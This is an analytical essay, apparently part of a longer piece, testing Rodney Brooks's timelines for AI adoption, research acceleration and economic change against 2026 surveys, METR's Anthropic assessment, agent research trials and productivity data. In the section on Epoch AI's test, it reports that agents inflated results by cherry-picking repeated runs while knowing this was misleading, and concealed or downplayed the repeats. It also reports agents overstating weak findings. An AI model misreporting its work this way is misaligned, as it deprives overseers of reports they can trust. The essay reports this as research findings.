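Bonney and colleagues asked about 15 business functions and found that most firms using AI (57 per cent) used it in three or fewer. Sales and marketing was the most common, at 52 per cent, followed by business strategy and IT. Production and distribution were among the least common. Among firms whose workers used generative AI, 85 per cent said workers used it to write or edit, and about half said they used it to find information.

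Two-thirds of the firms using AI said it only helped people with their tasks, without replacing any or creating new ones. Among firms that had replaced tasks, 71 per cent had replaced only a small number.

Individual workers vary just as much. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) calls adoption "widespread but shallow". People use generative AI in many occupations and for many tasks, but in most of these occupations and tasks, fewer than half of workers use it. Two people with the same job may therefore work quite differently, and it is hard to explain the difference by what the software can do. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. More than two-thirds regularly used AI themselves, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

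The workers' survey can be used to compare the spread of occasional and daily use. The last two columns below show the results of applying the same logistic formula to one year of growth.

| Use of generative AI at work | November 2024 | November 2025 | Year it would reach 90 per cent | Years after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any use | 31.0 per cent | 40.7 per cent | 2031 | 9 |
| At least once in the past week | 26.3 per cent | 35.2 per cent | 2032 | 10 |
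| Every day in the past week | 9.1 per cent | 12.0 per cent | 2039 | 17 |

These dates are not forecasts. Many jobs involve no screen, so daily use may never get near 90 per cent. With a sample of 5,000 to 6,000 people, the last date could easily be wrong by five years or more. Much of the delay comes from the lower starting point. Still, the stricter the measure, the closer the result is to Brooks's twenty years.

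Any use of generative AI is clearly spreading faster than computer use at work did. According to Goldschlag, the share of American workers who used a computer on the job took thirteen years, from 1984 to 1997, to rise from about 25 to 50 per cent. At the rate in the table, generative AI would make the same rise in under three years. The comparison slightly favours AI, because employers in 1984 had to buy the computers first.

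### Reorganising work around AI

Adoption can mean trying a tool, using it regularly or reorganising work around it. Brooks's figure of twenty years seems to refer to reorganisation. It would already be wrong if adoption meant trying a tool, and it is probably wrong for regular use too, unless that means using AI every working day. Hardly any studies measure reorganisation directly.

The Census working paper allows a rough guess at how far firms have gone with AI. If 18 per cent of firms use AI and two-thirds of those use it only to help people with existing tasks, then at most about 6 per cent of all firms have used it to replace tasks or create new ones. About 8 per cent use it in four or more functions. Neither figure measures quite what Brooks means, since a firm can replace one task without changing anything else, or rearrange a whole department without replacing any. But they suggest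 that three years after ChatGPT appeared, fewer than one firm in ten had gone very far.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, now accepts part of Brooks's explanation. In a podcast released in August 2026, he told David Senra that he had been wrong about some things, including the economy, which "just has so much inertia". He said that people keep buying from the same companies and want to use their tools in the same way, and that "we've all been too ambitious on timelines". He was grateful for the inertia because he thinks it will make the transition smoother.

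Sam Altman sells AI, so his admission that customers are slow to adopt it carries some weight. Wright (2026), in *Sam Altman Admits It’s Going to Take a Long Time Before AI Goes Mainstream*, calls it a camouflaged sales pitch, since a slow transition is less frightening. In the remarks Wright quotes, Altman gave no number of years, but he compared AI's customers to people who kept going to Blockbuster's video shops after Netflix had started mailing DVDs. That transition took thirteen years, from Netflix's start in 1997 to Blockbuster's bankruptcy in 2010.

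Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 300 million records of software work at 718 firms, comparing changes at firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools made programmers more productive at writing code, but the firms' output did not rise to match. With AI agents, this was because colleagues still had to review the code. Reviews took longer, and more of the code needed revising. Factory owners likewise saw limited gains when they attached an electric motor to their old shafts.

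Coyle and colleagues found that AI use in British firms is more closely associated with good management practices than the use of other technologies is. Firms that are good at setting targets or that let lower levels of the organisation develop products are more likely to use AI. This doesn't prove that good management causes adoption. If it does, though, cheaper and better models will help badly run firms less than the models' makers hope, because buying AI doesn't improve a firm's management.

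Some firms have reorganised quickly. For *Working with AI* (2026), the AI company Anthropic interviewed people at 58 businesses that use its model, Claude. The paper reports that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces. The interviewees were paying customers talking to their supplier, so their accounts can show that fast reorganisation is possible but not how common it is.

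Anthropic itself is the most extreme case. In an October 2026 securities filing, it stated that Claude had written over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September (Infobae, *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*, 2026). Daily code contributions per engineer were more than 45 times their 2024 level. Engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing it line by line. This change took about a year and a half from February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code.

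Anthropic's change is a reorganisation by any reasonable standard, and it took less than a tenth of the time Brooks allows. But it is also about the easiest case, because the company makes the tool, its engineers can fix whatever doesn't work, and it has every reason to show that the product is worth buying. The amount of code is also a poor measure of useful work, particularly when a machine can produce it so easily. An insurer with forty-year-old software and a regulator to satisfy would find reorganising much harder. Anthropic's example shows that firms don't always need decades to reorganise, but Brooks's claim is about how long most firms take.

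Firms may also benefit without much reorganising of their own. In 2024 a large Chinese e-commerce platform built generative AI into the software its sellers already used to run their shops. In *AI as Shared Business Infrastructure*, Barwick, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared small sellers that used the AI tools with similar ones that didn't, before and after adoption, and found that the tools raised monthly sales by 51.6 per cent. The smallest sellers had the largest percentage gains. They wrote fuller product descriptions, updated their listings more often and spent less staff time on each order.

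This is one platform, and an online shop is far simpler to run than a hospital or a bank. But the sellers didn't have to choose a model, connect it to their records or work out what to use it for, because the platform had done that for all of them. Windows spread in a similar way when computer makers installed it on their machines before selling them. If suppliers of accounting, payroll and medical software build AI into their products in the same way, many firms could skip most of the work that Brooks expects to take them twenty years.

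## Tests of whether AI shortens research

Brooks estimates that a new idea takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. He bases this figure on a time when people did all the research, but AI now does some of it. AI has probably helped one leading company improve its models about twice as fast, and it has solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. But AI agents have done badly when researchers left them to run a whole research project, and AI can do much less to speed up work that depends on physical experiments.

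### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. It took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

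METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The public evidence on whether AI shortens research comes mainly from an index that combines many tests of varying difficulty into one score. A single test is a poor measure of progress over several years, because early models fail nearly all of it and later ones pass nearly all of it. METR estimated that the index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This means that Anthropic made roughly two years of progress at the old pace in one year.

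Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that adding Anthropic's unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Someone who saw only the public models could argue that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old rate.

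METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. On a simple reading, progress without AI would be running at about 1.2 times its old rate. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, does not explain the acceleration. METR thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

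Outsiders can't check much of this reasoning, because Anthropic used its right to redact the report to remove most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR said Anthropic wanted to withhold confidential details that might speed up its competitors. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but said much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in more than one way. The public evidence alone makes some acceleration likely, but readers have to trust METR's judgement on how much of it AI caused.

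### How much faster the researchers are working

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted material.

Models improve both because companies train them with more computing power and because researchers find better methods. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, better methods have to supply all of the extra progress. If each had supplied half of the progress before, methods would have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double, since 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

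Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally,

pace of new methods = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

so tripling the pace with the same computing power takes nine times the labour, and doubling it takes four times. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because the easiest improvements get used up first. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

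The agreement between those two numbers is not very strong evidence, partly because people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had made them 19 per cent slower. Cotra's figure is also sensitive to its starting point. If AI had raised the overall pace by only 1.4 times, the same first two steps would give a labour speed-up of about 3.2.

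Kwa (2026), also at METR, started instead from the amount of code Anthropic's contributors merged, which was eight times as much a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa calculates that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone must have more than doubled a researcher's useful output. Others at METR disagree. One reader of Kwa's post objected that making code easier to produce lets a team test more product ideas without finding good ones any more often.

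In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised that work. The estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which might overstate Claude's role or miss human contributions that left no written record. A steady bias of this kind would distort the 26 per cent figure more than the increase since February. Bias alone is unlikely to explain such a large increase unless the rating method changed.

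Anthropic has tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude's score rose from 51 per cent in November 2025 to 64 per cent in April 2026. Choosing a next step is closer to deciding what is worth working on than leading a piece of work is, but it is still easier than choosing the project, which a person had already set up.

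### Agents that had to run a whole project

Two groups tested whether AI could do research without people choosing the direction. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked agents to invent a new way of improving a language model after its initial training. Epoch compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a method people had recently invented in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had never seen the paper describing that method. Each had 3,000 hours of graphics processor time and no internet access.

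Sol's method achieved at best 35 per cent of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared the methods after similar training times, the figure fell to 15 per cent. Sol's small gain also seems to have come from copying known techniques. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both agents then exaggerated what they had done. They repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores, and their working notes show that they knew this was misleading. If chance typically moves a score by one point, the best of ten identical runs will be about a point and a half too high on average. Fable 5 mentioned its repeats only in passing, and Sol left them out. A human researcher would therefore have had to check everything, which would have used up some of the time the agents were supposed to save.

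Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, probably had the human paper in their training data. Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the human method, while Fable 5.1 tried to do the same but stopped after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original. Owen and Bye conclude that AI has trouble both coming up with ideas and carrying them out, though they add that recent models do far better on this test than models from a year ago would have.

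*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent running Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on the main research questions from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data in a table no longer resemble the data a model learned from. The agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on using the model, extra money for experiments, and web access. For each question, one of the original researchers then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would.

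The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed directions much like those the human authors took. They tested their hypotheses on small datasets, some made up for the purpose, and presented weak negative results as important findings. Within ten hours both had dropped their most ambitious aims, and neither changed its approach much after that. They asked other AI systems dozens of times to review their drafts, never got an acceptance, and mostly responded by adding caveats. Both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

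Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the work they were grading. They had also spent months on their own answers to the same questions and may have preferred them. But Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software and saw nearly all the same failures. The scores also seem too low for reviewer bias alone to explain.

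These results are compatible with METR's. At Anthropic, experienced people choose the questions, notice when a line of work has failed and give the agents the parts they do well, whereas the agents in these two tests had to do everything. The models tested are also out of date already. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were improving fast and becoming harder to measure.

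### Mathematical problems solved in 2026

AI has done much better in mathematics. Several of the problems it solved in 2026 had been open for decades.

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart, given a fixed number of points on a flat surface. He conjectured that the number of pairs could grow only slightly faster than the number of points. An internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in May 2026, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026).

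The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, concerns formulas that turn one set of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. It held that if such a formula passes a certain test from calculus, another formula of the same kind can undo it. The METR note *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) credits the mathematician Alpöge and Claude Fable with a counterexample in three or more dimensions. Anyone with algebra software can check the counterexample by confirming that the formula passes the test but gives the same output for two different inputs.

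*I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, describes how Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP on 23 November. This algebraic relative of the P ≠ NP problem had been open since the late 1970s. The proofs show that no method using a reasonable number of additions and multiplications can calculate the permanent of a large grid of numbers. The permanent looks almost the same as the determinant, which is easy to calculate. Both companies also supplied versions for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof.

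The same day, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a method for finding the shortest set of links that connects a whole network. Its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network. Computer scientists had known of methods this fast since the 1990s, but those relied on random choices, and the new one does not. According to Aaronson, the three wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", and that their own work was to verify, simplify and clarify the result.

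Reliable checking lets an AI system succeed even if it is usually wrong. If each attempt at a problem has a one in a thousand chance of being right, three thousand independent attempts have about a 95 per cent chance of including a correct one, but this helps only if somebody can easily pick it out. Lean or algebra software can do that for some mathematical results. Developers can also use such checks in training, by rewarding a model for correct answers. Nobody has an equivalent program for deciding whether a research question is worth asking, which may be why the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did so badly at it.

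Easy checking doesn't guarantee faster progress, however. In its August note, METR looked for changes in the rate of discovery in several fields. Reports of software flaws had risen sharply. OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, had 39 in the first seven months of 2026, compared with 6 in all of 2025. Mathematics had probably sped up somewhat. But METR found no clear acceleration in public efforts to make algorithms more efficient, where a computer can score every attempt. The chess program Stockfish, for example, was still improving at about its usual rate. In a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, entrants credited AI in five entries, which together made up a fairly small share of the total improvement.

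This seems hard to reconcile with a doubling of the pace at Anthropic. One possible explanation is that companies keep their best methods secret. Anthropic also limits how much its public models will help with building frontier language models, and it can spend far more on running its own models than hobbyists can. The acceleration may also not extend far beyond companies with all of these advantages. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) examined preprints up to June and found little sign that individual papers contained more figures, tables or theorems than before. Brand concluded that the biggest effect of language models on open research so far might be more research about language models.

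### When AI speeds up only part of the work

A project can't go faster than the parts of it that AI doesn't speed up. If AI makes a share p of the work s times faster and leaves the rest alone, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

The work that AI doesn't speed up limits how much faster a whole project can go, a principle computer engineers call Amdahl's law. If AI makes 90 per cent of the work ten times faster, that part shrinks to 9 per cent of the project's original time, while the remaining 10 per cent takes as long as before. The project then takes 19 per cent of its original time, making it about 5.3 times faster. Even if AI did its share instantly, the project would be only ten times faster.

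Much research depends on physical experiments. A plant breeder has to wait for the crop to grow, and an engineer testing whether an artificial hand will last a year has to wear one out. The table applies the formula to an idea that would have taken 15 years, the middle of Brooks's range.

| Share of the time AI can speed up | Overall speed-up if that share goes 10 times faster | Time for a 15-year idea | Time if that share took no time at all |
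|---|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 5.3 times | 2.9 years | 1.5 years |
| 50 per cent | 1.8 times | 8.3 years | 7.5 years |
| 20 per cent | 1.2 times | 12.3 years | 12 years |

To bring a 15-year idea under ten years, AI would have to speed up at least 37 per cent of the work tenfold. If physical experiments and other waiting take up more than 63 per cent of the time, the idea stays within Brooks's range. In the bottom row, going from ten times faster to instant would save only about four months, so better models would make little difference.

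These calculations assume that researchers still need the same experiments. AI may be more useful for choosing better ones. If it halved the number of experiments in the bottom row as well as speeding up the rest, the 15 years would fall to 6.3. How often AI can reduce the number of experiments probably varies a lot between fields. Simulation is already good enough to replace many tests of an aircraft wing, but it is much worse at predicting what a new drug will do in a patient.

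The value of p is uncertain even for AI research, which is done almost entirely on computers, because training runs take time and computing power is scarce. Epoch AI has divided the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks and rated how far current AI automates each one, from 0 to 5. These ratings are a first step towards estimating p, though a task that takes up little of a researcher's day can still delay all the others.

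Things other than tasks can also delay research for years. Progress in neural networks depended on faster computers and more data, and faster researchers would not have shortened that delay much unless they had also sped up chipmaking.

### Which part of Brooks's claim is under pressure

Anthropic's acceleration fits Brooks's gold rush phase, because the company is improving LLMs, which rest on an idea that already works. Doubling the pace would bring a major variation every three months instead of every six. That matters a great deal for predicting what LLMs will be able to do in 2028, but it doesn't show that the next fundamental idea will arrive sooner.

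The mathematical results are a bigger problem for Brooks's account. He says some research takes much longer than twenty years because of "a really hard step which takes decades to crack". AI has now solved several problems that people had failed to solve for decades. When researchers can state such a step precisely and check the answer, how long it has gone unsolved is no longer a good guide to how much longer it will take.

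Erdős posed his question in 1946, but the idea that settled it may have been only days old when the proof was finished. A proof also needs no separate demonstration once someone has checked it. Brooks is writing about technologies, which have to work in a laboratory, so fast proofs don't directly contradict his time scale of ten to twenty years.

If AI conceived a successor to neural networks and got it working within a few years, that would contradict Brooks's time scales, but nothing in these studies comes close. The agents in Epoch AI's test could not match a single improvement to an existing training method, which is a much smaller task. Agents that can do a day's work on their own are so new, however, that none of their ideas could be ten years old yet. Brooks's figure could be disproved within a few years, but showing that it still holds for research done with AI would take until at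 least the mid-2030s.

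## Economic data and models of AI's effect on growth

AI has not reshaped the American economy so far. Productivity is growing faster than it did in the 2010s, but most of the improvement seems to have begun before ChatGPT, and AI's clearest economic effect is still companies' spending on data centres. This is consistent with Brooks's rule that reshaping an economy takes more than fifty years of deployment at scale, since he would not expect much after four years. Projections from economists' models range from a gain that few people would notice by 2040 to an economy that doubles every few years. The models differ mainly in how much work they assume people will still do, and for how long.

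### What would count as reshaping an economy

Brooks does not define a reshaped economy, but economists can measure several things he might mean. The most common measure is productivity, or output per hour of work. It grew about 1.5 per cent a year in the United States from 1973 to 1995 and about 3 per cent a year over the next decade, and most economists attribute much of the increase to computers. The faster growth began more than forty years after companies started selling computers in the early 1950s, and fourteen years after IBM released its personal computer in 1981.

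A technology can also change the mix of jobs. About 40 per cent of American workers were in farming in 1900, 12 per cent in 1950 and 2 per cent in 2000. A technology may also change labour's share of income, which is the share of what businesses produce that goes to workers as pay and benefits.

Small changes in productivity growth have large effects if they last. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, told the Chinese business outlet Yicai in July 2026 that he expected productivity growth to rise from 1.5 to about 2.5 per cent a year, rather than the 10 per cent some people in Silicon Valley hope for. Output per hour would then be 10 per cent higher after ten years than at the old rate, and 63 per cent higher after fifty. The faster growth would surely reshape the economy over those fifty years, but no single year would mark the change.

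### The latest American figures

The productivity and pay figures in this table come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The job figures come from a report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. Irwin and Brown (2026) describe the report's findings in *1m+ missing jobs*.

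| Measure | Latest figure | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Output per hour, year to the third quarter of 2026 | Up 2.4 per cent | 2.2 per cent a year since 1947 |
| Output per hour since the end of 2019 | Up 2.3 per cent a year | 1.5 per cent a year from 2007 to 2019 |
| Labour's share of output | 52.7 per cent | Lowest since records began in 1947 |
| White-collar jobs | About 31.9 million | About 33.4 million on the 2005–19 trend |

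The Bureau's first estimate of productivity growth over the year was lower, at 2.1 per cent (*Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, 2026). It also raised its estimate for the third quarter from an annual rate of 3.6 per cent to 4.9 per cent. Revisions of that size are a good reason not to draw strong conclusions from a single quarter.

The improvement since 2019 is harder to dismiss, because output per hour has grown 0.8 points a year faster for nearly seven years and is now about 5 per cent higher than it would have been at the earlier rate. Furman guessed in July that AI had contributed about half a percentage point in total, a tenth of that gain. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) at the Federal Reserve also conclude that most of the pickup predates today's AI, and they think most of the transition is still to come.

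Other economists see either more or less evidence of gains from AI. Imas wrote in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* in March 2026 that large upward revisions to the data were showing signs of such gains. Ilian Mihov, of the business school INSEAD, told Yicai that the rise in labour productivity in 2024 and 2025 did not come from total factor productivity, the part of output that the amount of labour and capital doesn't explain. He calculated that total factor productivity was falling in 2026, though he said this before the strong third quarter.

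Studies of industries haven't settled AI's effect on productivity. In *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*, Highfill and Samuels (2026) found in their main analysis that AI raised productivity and saved on inputs, but the result was less robust when they set up the analysis differently. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’*, reports that Goldman Sachs found no meaningful relationship across the economy but gains of about 30 per cent in two specific uses.

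Goldman's two findings are compatible. Suppose 40 per cent of workers use AI for 5 per cent of their hours, and it saves 30 per cent of the time they spend on those tasks. The economy-wide saving is 0.40 × 0.05 × 0.30, or 0.6 per cent of working time. That is close to Furman's guess, and it would be very hard to find in statistics that the Bureau can revise by 0.3 points in a month. The saving raises output only if people use the time to produce something.

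### Missing jobs and the shrinking labour share

The gap of 1.5 million white-collar jobs is the difference between actual employment and the 2005–19 trend extended forward. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers say employers mostly stopped hiring rather than laying people off. They suspect AI but also mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom.

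The timing suggests that AI didn't start the decline. In September 2023, five months into it, fewer than 5 per cent of American firms told the Census Bureau that they were using AI. AI could still be prolonging the decline. The report also found that in industries with widespread AI use, the share of job advertisements for entry-level work was 3 to 8 per cent below its 2021–26 average in the year to June 2026, while it was virtually unchanged across the broader economy. This is better evidence of AI's effect than the trend line, because high interest rates affect every industry. It isn't conclusive, since some industries that use a lot of AI, such as software, also hired heavily during the pandemic, and firms that hired too many people may cut back on beginners first.

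Even if AI caused the whole gap, the effect would amount to about 1 per cent of American jobs. That matters a great deal to recent graduates, but it is small compared with the shift out of farming, which more than a quarter of the workforce left in fifty years.

Labour's share of output is at a record low, and over the past year hourly pay rose only 0.7 per cent after inflation while output per hour rose 2.4 per cent. A forecaster who expects AI to replace workers would predict both. But labour's share has been falling since about 2000, after staying above 60 per cent for most of the second half of the twentieth century, so new lows could be a continuation of that decline.

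### Building AI compared with using it

Building data centres adds to GDP, whether or not anyone finds a good use for them. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, tried to isolate this effect by running the Federal Reserve's main model of the American economy with and without the extra investment in data centres and their equipment.

By the third quarter of 2026 this spending was 1.3 per cent of GDP above its earlier trend. Furman assumes that about three-quarters of it goes on imports, which add to other countries' output. The remaining quarter is about 0.3 per cent of GDP, and his simulation gives the same figure for the total effect. AI has also raised share prices, and people who feel richer spend more. With that extra spending included, GDP is about 0.6 per cent higher and unemployment about 0.3 percentage points lower.

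These effects are small for such a large building programme. The construction and equipment now cost about $840 billion a year. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* (2026) describes projected spending of $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, which is larger relative to the economy than the American railway, highway or telecoms booms. But even if the extra spending kept growing by half a per cent of GDP every year, GDP would be only about 0.7 per cent higher at the end of 2028 in Furman's simulation.

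Some AI investment also displaces other spending. The Fed keeps interest rates higher when demand is strong, which discourages people from building other things. Private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8 per cent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 per cent, and factory construction fell by 22 per cent in a year. Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Fed's blog, reports that demand from AI companies has raised the price of some inputs and that buyers of consumer electronics are now paying more as a result.

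None of this is much evidence about Brooks's fifty years. The boost comes from building data centres, so it would be the same if they were never used, and it would end when construction stopped. Furman leaves the benefits of using AI out of his simulation. He believes they have begun, and that "if you squint, you can see signs of it", but he calls the signs "debatable and not large". In July the Federal Reserve (2026) published a list of indicators for distinguishing investment-led growth from a real transformation. It found limited signs of transformation in output and jobs, although financial markets were reacting strongly to every change in the narrative about AI.

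### The productivity J-curve

Productivity statistics can also miss progress while it is happening, as Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explained in their 2021 paper "The Productivity J-Curve". Firms that adopt a general-purpose technology, one that is useful across most of the economy, have to retrain staff, reorganise work and clean up their records. The statistics count the paid hours this takes, but mostly don't count the resulting improvement in the firm's organisation as output.

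A hypothetical company has 100 people who each produce $100,000 worth of services a year. It moves ten of them onto a project to reorganise its work around AI. Measured output falls from $10 million to $9 million while hours stay the same, so productivity appears to drop by 10 per cent. But if the project is worth the $1 million in lost services, the company has produced as much as before. If all 100 people then return to their ordinary work and produce $12 million a year, productivity appears to jump by a third, though it is only 20 per cent higher than before the project. On a graph, the dip followed by the rise looks like a J.

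Brynjolfsson and his co-authors tried to measure the hidden investment using share prices. If investors value a company at much more than its buildings and machines cost, they presumably think it owns something else of value. The three calculated that total factor productivity was 15.9 per cent higher by the end of 2017 than official figures showed, after allowing for hidden investment connected with computers and software. The method is awkward to apply to AI because overly optimistic investors would push up share prices and make the hidden investment look larger than it is.

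Furman divides today's firms into roughly three groups. Some have hired people to work out how to use AI but have gained little so far, which puts them on the downward part of the productivity J-curve. Most have not really started. Perhaps a tenth have worked out how to use it and are getting large gains. If he is right, productivity could rise a good deal even if the models stopped improving, because firms that haven't started could copy those that have succeeded.

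However, the dip can't be offsetting much growth at the moment. If firms employing a quarter of American workers spent 4 per cent of their staff's time on reorganisation, they would reduce measured output by 1 per cent. If AI had already made the economy 10 per cent more productive, a dip of that size wouldn't explain why the gain doesn't show in the data.

Optimists can also use the J-curve to explain away low productivity, since they can always call it the dip. The theory is useful only if it includes a date for the rise, and Brynjolfsson has more or less given one. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports his view that American productivity growth doubled in 2025 as the economy entered the curve's "harvest phase". If he is right, growth should stay well above its old rate for the next few years. For now, Carollo and colleagues' finding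 that the pickup began before generative AI spread is evidence against his view.

### Acemoglu's estimate and how it has aged

The best-known low estimate of AI's effect is by Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won a Nobel prize in 2024. In "The Simple Macroeconomics of AI", published as a working paper that year, he multiplied the share of work that AI would affect over ten years by the savings on that work:

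gain in total factor productivity = share of tasks affected × labour saved on them × labour's share of their cost

= 0.046 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066, or 0.66 per cent

Acemoglu started from an estimate that AI could help with tasks worth 19.9 per cent of the economy. He assumed that firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23 per cent of those tasks within the decade, which gives the 4.6 per cent. The labour saving of 27 per cent is the average of two experiments, one with customer-service agents (14 per cent) and one with people writing documents (40 per cent). He thought even 0.66 per cent might be too high because the experiments used tasks that are easy for AI to learn, so he lowered it to 0.53 per cent.

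The method is sound for small changes, but the inputs are out of date. The 23 per cent figure came from a study of whether computer vision was worth its cost, and costs have since fallen a long way. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that improved methods make models three times more efficient every year. Later in 2024, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put different inputs into the same formula and got a range of 0.07 to 1.24 points a year. Their middle estimate was 0.68, roughly ten times Acemoglu's. The table shows how much the result depends on the first two inputs when labour's share of cost is held at 0.535.

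| Share of tasks affected | Labour saved on them | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 4.6 per cent (Acemoglu) | 27 per cent | 0.66 per cent |
| 19.9 per cent | 27 per cent | 2.9 per cent |
| 19.9 per cent | 50 per cent | 5.3 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 50 per cent | 13.4 per cent |

The last row would add about 1.3 points a year to growth, a little less than computers seem to have added around 2000. This would require AI to save half the labour on half of all work. People use AI for far less than that now, but it might be capable of it by the mid-2030s.

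If Furman's guess of half a point so far is correct, the gain is already close to Acemoglu's total for ten years. The comparison is rough because Furman is talking about output per hour, which can also rise when workers have more equipment. Even so, Acemoglu's figure looks too low. According to the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025), AI's effect on overall productivity had also been minimal so far but could be quite large this decade.

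His formula treats AI as a tool for making existing tasks cheaper and leaves out new products and faster research. Baily, Byrne and colleagues argue that generative AI also helps people invent. But they are cautious about speed, because putting revolutionary technologies to use across an economy has historically been "a protracted process".

### Models in which growth accelerates

Some economists and AI researchers expect AI to make the economy grow faster than it ever has. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviews the arguments for growth about ten times as fast as today's. It concludes that such growth is plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but that confidence in it is unwarranted.

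The argument starts from what limits growth now. A company that buys more machines eventually runs out of people to operate them, so each extra machine adds less than the one before. If AI and robots could do all the work, an investor could buy the workers too, and the returns would stop shrinking. Growth would then be

growth rate = share of output invested × yearly output per dollar of capital − yearly wear and tear

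In an economy that invests a quarter of its output and loses 5 per cent of its capital to wear each year, growth depends on how much each dollar of capital produces. If it produces 33 cents a year, the economy grows about 3 per cent a year. If a dollar spent on machine workers produces a dollar a year, the economy grows 20 per cent a year and doubles in under four years. AI that also does research would keep raising the output per dollar, so growth would speed up.

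*GATE* (2025) describes Epoch AI's model of this process. In the model, investment pays for chips and for research into better chips and software. Both increase effective computing power, which combines the number of chips with how efficiently programs use them. More effective computing power lets AI do a larger share of tasks, with more machine workers on each. Output rises, and some of the extra output pays for more chips.

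GATE also includes factors that can slow growth. Expanding factories and data centres quickly is costly, land and natural resources may be fixed, and users can set how much production suffers if some tasks lag behind. Epoch AI acknowledges several simplifications, such as a fixed list of tasks and no allowance for training data shortages.

For Brooks's argument, the most important simplification in GATE is that a single planner makes the investment decisions for the good of everyone. In the basic version, the planner also knows how AI will develop. The model leaves out people who wait to see how the software works for a competitor or who prefer their old accounts system. It can show how fast the economy could change if people adopted AI as soon as it was worthwhile, but not whether they will adopt it that quickly.

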